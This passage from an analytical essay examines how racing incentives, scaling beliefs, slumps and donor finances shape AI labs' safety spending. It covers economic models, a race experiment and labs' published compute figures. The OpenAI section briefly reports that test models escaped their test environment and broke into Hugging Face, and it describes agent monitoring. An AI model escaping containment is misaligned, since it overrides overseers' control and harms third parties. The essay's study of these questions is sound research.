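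A contest simpler than theirs can show why. Suppose a lab's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed, and the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its budget it spent on safety. A safe AI is worth 100 to the winner, and an unsafe one costs every lab 100. When each lab does the best it can, given what the others do, the results are:

| Number of labs | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Average result for each lab |
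|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 |

With five labs, each loses 14 on average. A lab that dropped out while the others carried on would lose 29, because a disaster would still hurt it but it could no longer win. Dziuda explains real firms' behaviour the same way in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

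Here a larger expected prize represents a stronger belief in scaling. If two labs come to expect a prize of 1,000 instead of 100, while each would still lose 100 in a disaster, they raise the share they spend on speed from 20% to 31%. If they expect the loss to grow tenfold too, the share stays at 20%. Optimism about AI therefore reduces safety only if it raises the value of winning relative to the loss from a disaster.

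Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few competitors, more resources can improve safety because firms can invest more in it while also developing faster. So a boom that gives three labs more compute might make the race safer, while one that funds ten new entrants makes it more dangerous.

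*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier found a different effect of entry. In its model, the danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's incentives determine which levels can last. The effect of another entrant therefore depends on how a model links one lab's behaviour to everyone's risk, and nobody has measured that link for real labs.

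### Cheaper compute

Chips get cheaper every year for a given amount of computing, and a lab could spend the saving on speed, safety or both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice with two power laws, one for performance (p) and one for safety (s):

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^−θ

A lab uses Xp compute for performance and Xs compute for safety. The exponents β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to compute, and A and B are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are s, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

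If a lab quadruples both kinds of compute, s is multiplied by 4^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and s starts at 9. If θ is 0.5, s rises to 12.7 and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 93%. If θ is 1.5, s falls to 6.4 and the chance falls to 86%. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical labs compete and choose their own split, cheaper compute also makes them safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if it is above. They checked this by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it.

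Belief in scaling corresponds most closely to β, the effect of compute on performance. Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 0.8. If β is 0.5, cheaper compute improves safety, but if it is 0.7, cheaper compute reduces it. A higher β also gives labs a reason to change the split. In equilibrium, two identical labs that lose only the prize in a disaster will choose

Xp/Xs = (β/α) × [(1 + s)/2 − θ]

With s at 9 and θ at 1, the bracket equals 4. If β and α are equal, labs put four times as much compute into performance as into safety, so safety gets 20%. If β is twice α, safety gets only 11%. The 11% figure somewhat overstates the fall, because s drops when labs neglect safety, and extra safety work then becomes more valuable to them.

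The model also applies when labs expect AI to be more profitable. If a lab loses only the prize in a disaster, doubling the prize has the same effect as halving the price of compute. Higher expected revenue can therefore raise or lower safety, again depending on θ, α and β.

Nobody knows these exponents for the dangers that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. This is only slight evidence that safety keeps up, because a chatbot's harmlessness is a poor guide to whether a lab could control an AI more capable than its researchers.

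Subsidizing compute for a careful lab could also backfire. In some of the cases studied, the less careful rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and total risk rises. A subsidy large enough to put one lab beyond competition lowers total risk, because that lab can then win without neglecting safety.

### Gan's three uses of compute

In Gan's model of racing labs, labs divide their compute between serving customers, making models more capable and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The model starts when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Over this period, a capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1.

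Gan assumes that a lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does. Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the speed of progress at a given level of F, but AI also helps with the research, which becomes ten times as productive by the end. The hazard from one line of development at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, and k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to S, which reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

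A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge reduces the risk far more than the longer exposure raises it. After 18 months of safety research, the hazard is 21% of what it would have been without any, and after 69 months it is 0.3%.

| Three labs | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
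|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Deciding separately, but with no advantage in arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Under a common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In the model, a common rule binds every lab to the same research share, set at the level that is best for the labs together. The rule cuts capability research more than 800-fold but lengthens the period by a factor of less than four, because compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. This compute growth is one of the least realistic parts of the model, since companies would be unlikely to keep buying compute at that rate for almost six years while using hardly any of it to improve their models.

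The 18-month and 75% figures are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Gan instead starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe for racing labs, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### How the contest gets its weight

Gan attributes about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule to the contest for the prize but, as noted earlier, he chose the contest's strength to fit an assumed speed. He did so in four steps:

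1. He assumes that racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research.
2. At that share, a month's delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points, but without a contest the labs would accept it for 0.75.
3. Since the labs are assumed not to slow down, the contest has to supply the missing 7.5 points. In the model it supplies κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning.
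4. Gan assumes that π is one half, so with three labs κ has to be 0.075 a month. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

If Gan had assumed that π was one quarter, a κ of 0.15 would have fitted just as well. The calculation uses no data on customers or past leads. If real labs put half their compute into research because their leaders think the danger is small, the method would still lead him to attribute their speed to the contest. The 65% also averages two very different results. Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap if it comes first, but only 39% if Gan has already made each lab count all the danger from its own research.

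The model is more informative about the effect of changing the prize. With κ fixed at 0.075, lowering the prize's share of industry value from 50% to 25% cuts research from 50% of compute to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Raising the share to 75% increases research to the maximum of 95% and the risk to 81%. Changing the share is the closest the model comes to changing the belief that the leading lab will take most of the gains. Adding labs has a similar effect to raising the share. Two labs would use 11% of their compute for research and run a 53% risk, while four would use 95% and run an 81% risk.

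Gan fixes the share of compute that labs give to safety at 5%, so his results don't show labs cutting it. Racing makes his labs less safe by leaving less time for safety research. He had to fix the share because serving customers earns nothing in the model, whereas real labs need that revenue to pay for chips. If his labs could choose, they would move compute from customers to safety.

Gan also tests requiring every lab to raise its safety share to 25%. The labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on research would reduce it to 4.1%. In this model, a higher safety share therefore helps, but much less if labs are allowed to speed up in response. One lab slowing down alone also has little effect. If it cuts its research to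 the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

### People in a simulated race

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them up to act as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

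The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even in the 90% group, the temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. If two players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. If one of them switched to Unsafe once, that player would win outright, at a 10% risk of a setback, and earn about 99 points on average. But if both chose Unsafe every time, each would earn only about 7 points on average.

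The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The rival's last choice was a much better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, but in another the effect could have been due to chance. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly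 negative. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

The experiment suggests that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when the risk to themselves is large. It can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every player had a competitor. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Players' decisions over a few pounds may also be a poor guide to a company's decisions, because its board, staff and customers all have opinions about safety.

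### Customers, liability and shared danger

Competition can also reward safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model and several businesses that build products on it, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. The model's mistakes, such as bad legal advice, cost these businesses money, and the businesses can reduce the mistakes by paying for more safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a business with fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

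The supplier of the AI model may invest too little in safety, because the businesses don't pay it for the full benefit of a safer model. This weakens the optimistic case for frontier labs, which are in the supplier's position when they sell to other companies. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, not catastrophes, but a lab could have excellent customer service and still lose control of a powerful system.

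In the model, accidents decline with safety data according to a power law, so a lab's confidence in scaling can apply to safety as well. Suppose ten times as much safety data halves the cost of accidents. In a simplified version with one firm, if sales double, it becomes worthwhile to buy about 70% more safety data. The firm spends more on safety because it expects to grow, but safety becomes a smaller share of its business.

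A lab's incentives also depend on who its customers are. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, expects governments and businesses to be more careful buyers than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is. This gives a lab like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, a commercial reason to invest in safety. But a model that a lab uses only to build its next model has no outside customers who could refuse to buy it, and CNAS warns that labs' internal use of AI is hard for governments to oversee.

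Liability could make a lab pay for harm to other people. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when two firms will release AI that may be unsafe. They find that a single firm's incentives match society's when the ratio of harm it doesn't pay for to harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' gain to its profit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. This rule wouldn't work for a catastrophe far larger than the firm's wealth, because the firm couldn't pay its share.

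When two firms compete, a first-mover advantage can lead both to release too early, even under the right liability rule. Choi and colleagues name scaling laws as one source of this advantage. They also find that the danger of a race grows when the two technologies are similar. It is then more likely that both are safe, and a firm gains most from a head start when its rival's product is safe. Labs that follow the same scaling recipe may build similar systems.

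But firms sometimes wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's release. In the model, as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and finally neither releases early. Shared danger can therefore restrain labs if they think it is large enough. It does not affect the decision in Tan's *The Suicide Region*, where players choose only whether to go first, but it does affect the decision when a lab's own safety work can reduce the danger.

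### When belief in scaling lowers the safety share

A lab is most likely to cut its safety share if it believes the leader will take most of the gains. If it expects large gains for every competent lab, it may instead raise its safety share, because it has more to lose in a disaster whoever leads. In the simple contest with two labs, each spent 20% of its budget on speed. If each also expected to earn another 300 whoever won, unless there was a disaster, it would spend only 9% on speed. So far several labs have grown at once, which better fits the case where many labs gain, though a lab that expects AI to automate research soon may think this will change.

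The belief that more compute brings progress lowers the safety share if labs think compute improves capability more effectively than safety. A lab that expected safety research to scale equally well would have no such reason to change its split, and it might even raise the safety share if it thought larger models would be harder to control. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, increasing θ from 1 to 2 raises the share from 20% to 25% when α and β are equal and s is still 9. A confident forecast that scaling will produce extraordinary capabilities is incomplete if it ignores new dangers.

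Predictable scaling returns increase competitive pressure on labs that learn they are nearly tied and reduce it for a lab that learns it is far ahead. Predictability could also help a lab plan its safety work by letting it estimate when a dangerous capability might arrive, but labs are much better at forecasting a model's loss than its particular capabilities.

A falling safety share doesn't necessarily mean less safety work. Suppose a lab triples its compute while the share it gives to safety falls from 10% to 5%. It now has 50% more compute for safety and about 3.2 times as much for performance. In Jensen and colleagues' model, with α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, the odds of avoiding a disaster would still fall by 31%, from 9:1 to about 6:1.

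## What labs spend on safety, and how boom and slump change it

Labs publish very little about how much they spend on safety. The few available figures cover such different things that a lab with a higher figure may be doing less safety work.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose this measure partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research.

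The 6% understates what Anthropic does for safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses of its models. Safety research also tends to need much less compute than training a frontier model, so a lab could have a tenth of its researchers working on safety and give them far less than a tenth of its chips.

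Reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind, which would not be a measure of safety work.

If the week in July was typical, about $0.6 billion of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026 went to safety. But a single week may not be typical, because safety's share depends on what else is running. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for other research. If it then starts a training run that needs another 50 units, the safety share drops from 6% to 4%, even though safety research still uses 6 units.

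### OpenAI's two 20% figures

OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring would add about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the monitoring covers only the riskiest work and that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. OpenAI introduced it after models the company was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also paused some training for two weeks.

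If the monitored work uses a quarter of a lab's compute, a 20% overhead comes to about 5% of the total. Monitoring can stop an AI agent from doing damage today, while safety research may produce methods that make later models safer. Anthropic also monitors its agents, and according to IT之家 its system checked over a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Counting safety staff would therefore miss most of this work.

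In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than humans to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

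Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its compute would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only compute secured by mid-2023. OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of that year and the end of 2025, so a fifth of the earlier total was about 2% of the later one. The 2% figure is a rough estimate, since OpenAI may have counted capacity it had ordered but not yet received.

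### Why the figures can't be compared

| Figure | What counts as safety | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Research meant only to improve safety | Research compute in one week of July 2026 |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Monitoring of risky work | The compute used by the monitored work |
| OpenAI, 20% | Research on aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by July 2023, to be used over four years |

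A lab could also honestly report several different safety shares. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical report in which a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research such as safety, 4% for safety classifiers and most of the rest for customers. If all the other research counts as safety, safety research is 4% of total compute but about 6% of research compute. Adding the classifiers raises safety to 8% of total compute.

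Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would count doubtful cases as capability work, because a company that faces a limit on capability research has a reason to relabel it as safety work. Anthropic also doesn't count work with both effects as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring labs to spend a minimum amount of compute on safety research and to publish that research, so that auditors wouldn't need to classify each project.

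Published papers can be counted even when budgets are secret, but the count doesn't measure spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily. This could mean that Anthropic does proportionally less safety research, or that its product teams now publish more.

### A falling share or a falling amount

Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year. At that rate, the company could halve the share of compute spending that goes to safety over a year and still spend twice as much on safety compute. The amount would fall only if Anthropic cut the share from 6% to below 1.5%.

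Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Even if a fifth of that had gone to safety, which nobody has reported, the amount would have been $87 million. Anthropic now spends $0.6 billion on safety per half-year, an annual rate about 13 times as high. So if safety's share of its spending has fallen since 2023, the amount it spends on safety has almost certainly still risen a lot.

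If researchers want to understand one existing model, the amount a lab spends on safety matters more than its share of the budget, because the lab's other spending doesn't make their task harder. But if every increase in a lab's compute produces more capable models with new ways to fail, safety work may have to grow as fast as everything else to keep up, and the share would then matter more.

### Jones on what society should spend

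In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people already pay to avoid dying. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

American government agencies value reductions in risk at about $10 million for each death they prevent on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if we count only the people alive today.

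Spending one per cent of American GDP on AI safety would take roughly $315 billion a year, or $900 a person. Over ten years, ignoring interest, that comes to $9,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.09 percentage points. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in that decade, the spending would have to cut that chance by about a tenth.

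Nobody knows whether it could. There may be too few capable researchers to use $315 billion a year, roughly 270 times Anthropic's estimated annual rate of spending on safety compute. If safety research can't reduce the danger at all, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however large the danger. Jones's argument therefore best supports spending much more than now and finding out what works.

His figure is also a target for a whole country. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend less, because most of the people a catastrophe would kill aren't its shareholders. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Raising 1% of American GDP would take a tax equal to about 40% of what the five largest builders are spending on all their capital projects in 2026.

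### Gan on how a lab should divide its compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts instead from a lab's fixed supply of chips. He supposes that a regulator can order the lab to do more safety research and asks which other activities the compute should come from. He uses the same 18-month period and starting division of compute as in his model of racing labs.

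If s is the share of compute that safety gets, the lab gains safety knowledge at a rate proportional to

y = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/5%)

At the usual pace, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, such as learning from studying models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning overall by only about a fifth.

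The regulator may take compute from customers as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have got during the 18 months. It can take 22% of their compute within this limit, because customers can give up their least valuable uses first. Safety's share then rises to 14.8%, and the lab learns 36% faster.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
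|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Fixed shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| One change during the period | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Up to eleven changes | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three rules with extra safety, but spending early works better. Knowledge gained at the start protects against nearly all of the later danger. The lab also has fewer chips and weaker models early on, so customers lose less when it diverts a given share to safety. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% at full speed, the last rule lowers it to 14%.

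Taking the compute from capability research instead would delay better models, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for those models. In Gan's model, the choice depends on whether the research chips can serve customers as soon as the lab has finished developing its most capable model. If they can, delay has a large downside, and the compute for extra safety work should come from serving customers. If they can't, some of it should come from capability research as well.

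The answer also changes if research already uses more than 64% of compute, because cutting its share by a percentage point then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes compute for free users, so research's share could still be below 64%. If the share is above 64%, his model implies that Anthropic should slow its capability research before taking more compute from paying customers.

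The fall from 75% to 51% depends on how effective safety research is assumed to be. Gan set its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a judgement he takes from the AI Futures Project. No one has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk. The advice to spend early depends less on this assumption, though it could be wrong if safety research became much more productive as models improved.

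Gan also examines a regulator who must set the shares before knowing how safety research works. In most of the cases he tests, not knowing this raises the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points. But if safety work also speeds up capability research, the increase can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed compute. Auditors' difficulty in telling the two kinds of work apart therefore matters for the size of the budget as well as for the labels.

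In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists made the simpler proposal that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% looks very low by that standard, but it covers only compute, and safety's share would probably be higher in a budget that included salaries.

### What a slump would give safety researchers

During a boom, a lab that gives chips to safety research gives up money it could have earned by using them to serve customers. In a glut, a lab with long contracts has to pay even for chips that would otherwise sit idle, so it could let safety researchers use them at almost no extra cost. A university that rents its compute would also pay less for it.

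Slower progress would also give researchers more time. Suppose a slump stretches the 18 months in Gan's model to 30, and the lab cuts its safety work. By his formula, the lab would still finish with at least as much safety knowledge as before unless it cut safety's share of compute by more than 96%. That result depends mostly on the assumption that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. If learning were proportional to the lab's safety spending, a 40% cut would cancel the benefit of the extra year.

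Learning that needs no extra chips still needs people, and a slump threatens their jobs more than it threatens the supply of chips. A lab might have revenue of 100, compute bills of 70 that it can't cancel, and other costs of 25, including staff. If revenue falls by 10%, the lab has 20 left after paying for compute, so it has to cut its other spending by 20% to avoid a loss.

Anthropic is in a similar position. In its share prospectus, which Kahn quotes, the company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, and it warned that its growth rate would probably decline. Managers under that pressure may keep the researchers whose work will help sell the next model. Safety staff who make the product more reliable would be fairly secure, but those who study dangers that may be years away would be easier to cut, because customers wouldn't notice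 their absence.

Microsoft made a cut of this kind during the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that the company's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, soon after agreeing to invest billions more in OpenAI. It kept a separate office for responsible AI, so the case shows that one team was vulnerable to cuts, not that Microsoft gave up on safety.

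### Donors who own shares in labs

Charities pay for much of the safety research outside the labs, and some of their donors have invested in the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are two of the largest donors to AI safety, and both were early investors in Anthropic. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce donations just as labs were cutting staff.

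Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of AI shares and gives away 5% a year. That $50 million a year pays for $35 million of salaries and $15 million of compute. If the shares fall by 60%, the fund can give only $20 million. Even if the price of compute halves, the same work would cost $42.5 million, so the fund could pay for less than half of it.

Donors have cut back abruptly before. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It had committed about $160 million by September 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants. That same year, Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz largely funds, cut its planned grants to one group of global health charities from $500 million to $350 million after its available assets fell by about 40%.

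A donor could avoid this problem by selling AI shares during the boom. But Brigitte Roth Tran argued in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) that a charity may do better to own shares in an industry it considers harmful, because it will then have the most money when the industry is growing and the harm is greatest. This strategy suits AI safety if shares fall because the technology fell short of expectations, since safety research would then be less urgent. But if shares fall because revenue came late or lenders lost patience, the charity will have less money while the models keep getting more capable.

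### Airlines, factories and mines

Other industries offer some evidence on whether companies short of money neglect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents. An operating margin five percentage points lower was associated with an accident rate about 5% higher the following year, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the study.

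An effect of 5% is modest, partly because regulators inspect airlines and passengers avoid those that crash. No regulator enforces a minimum amount of research on controlling future AI, and a lab that neglects this research may go years without an accident. Financial trouble could therefore affect this research more than it affected aircraft maintenance. Poor management might explain some of Rose's result, since it can cause both low profits and accidents.

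Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw addressed this problem more directly in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), using American injury records from the 2000s. They found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or lost cash, and fell when companies gained cash. One of their tests used a 2004 law that briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5% instead of 35%, which gave some companies a windfall unrelated to how well they managed safety.

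Pressure from investors can affect safety even at companies that aren't short of cash. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) that injury rates were 5–15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at others. They attribute this to managers close to a target increasing workloads or cutting safety spending to reach it. Anthropic has faced such forecasts since it went public.

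Safety at American metal mines got worse during booms, contrary to what these studies would suggest. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022), by Kerwin Charles, Matthew Johnson and colleagues, found that injuries and violations of safety rules increased when metal prices rose. Higher prices gave the mines more money for safety, but they also made every hour of lost production more expensive, and the second effect was stronger. When a mine received more cash without a new reason to produce more, injuries fell.

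AI labs in 2026 resemble the mines when prices are high. They have plenty of money, but every chip and every month is worth a great deal. A slump would reduce both their cash and the value of each chip. A lab inside a rich company such as Google might then become more careful, because it could still afford safety work and would lose fewer sales by doing it. A lab with large fixed bills and falling revenue would be more like Rose's small airlines.

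Outsiders might also hear less about problems. In *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?* (2006), Jan Boone and Jan van Ours compared 16 rich countries and found that reported workplace accidents fell as unemployment rose, but fatal accidents did not. They concluded that workers report fewer injuries when they are afraid of losing their jobs, while deaths get reported either way. Researchers at a lab that is cutting staff may likewise hesitate to report a problem that would delay a product.

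A published safety share could be just as misleading in a slump. If Anthropic halved its spending on research compute to $4.85 billion per half-year and cut the safety portion from about $0.6 billion to $0.4 billion, the share would rise from 6% to 8%.

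## Pauses and common rules when everyone expects scaling to pay

A slump would force the labs to slow down. They could also choose to slow down, and in 2026 several of their leaders said they wanted to. But a lab that expects returns from more compute expects the same for its rivals, so before slowing down it has to consider what those rivals will do in the meantime.

### When two firms will hold back

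In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm that stops can't start again. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, lets two firms change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster that may grow with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

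Until then, a firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B its rival's. Racing adds α to the growth rate of a firm's profit, and a racing rival subtracts β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β.

If both instead move along the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but nothing can go wrong. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if

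effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth both firms give up by pacing. The effective hazard is a constant rate of disaster, set so that a race from the threshold at that rate is worth as much to the firms as the real race, where the danger may rise as the race continues.

This condition compares both firms racing with both firms pacing, but each firm controls only its own choice. If a firm with a small lead slows to the threshold while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α, because only its own progress slows. The danger has to exceed this higher figure before slowing down is better for the firm whatever its rival does. When the danger is between the two figures, both firms racing and both firms pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.

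The table applies these formulas to some invented annual rates.

| Case | α | β | g | Only racing if the hazard is below | Only pacing if the hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Capability earns more | 24% | 10% | 0.5 | 7% | 12% |
| Capability takes more from the rival | 24% | 14% | 0.5 | 5% | 12% |
| Safety advances faster | 20% | 10% | 0.75 | 2.5% | 5% |

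At a hazard of 6% a year, firms in the starting case can hold back together. If they come to believe that capability earns more, that hazard is no longer enough to restrain them, and they race. But if the extra earnings are taken entirely from the rival, holding back together still pays at hazards of 5% or more, while racing can persist at hazards up to 12%. Over a wider range of hazards, then, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

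Real labs have been growing much faster than this. If both labs' profits would double every year under racing and every two years under pacing, the hazard would have to reach 0.35 a year, or about a 29% chance of disaster within a year, before pacing together became more profitable. The threshold is so high partly because the model's firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

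When both outcomes are possible, even a small expected loss can keep a firm racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead considers slowing to the threshold until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival will then pace too, but if the rival will keep racing, it leaves the firm about 1.5% worse off than racing from the start, so the firm races. Firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any departure.

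Restraint can also come too late. In the model, a firm far above the threshold prefers to keep racing, because it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up and its existing AI models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The threat to race in response works only if a firm finds out soon enough that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which rivals can't see it. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival paces at half speed builds a lead equal to six months of racing. It keeps that lead because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it.

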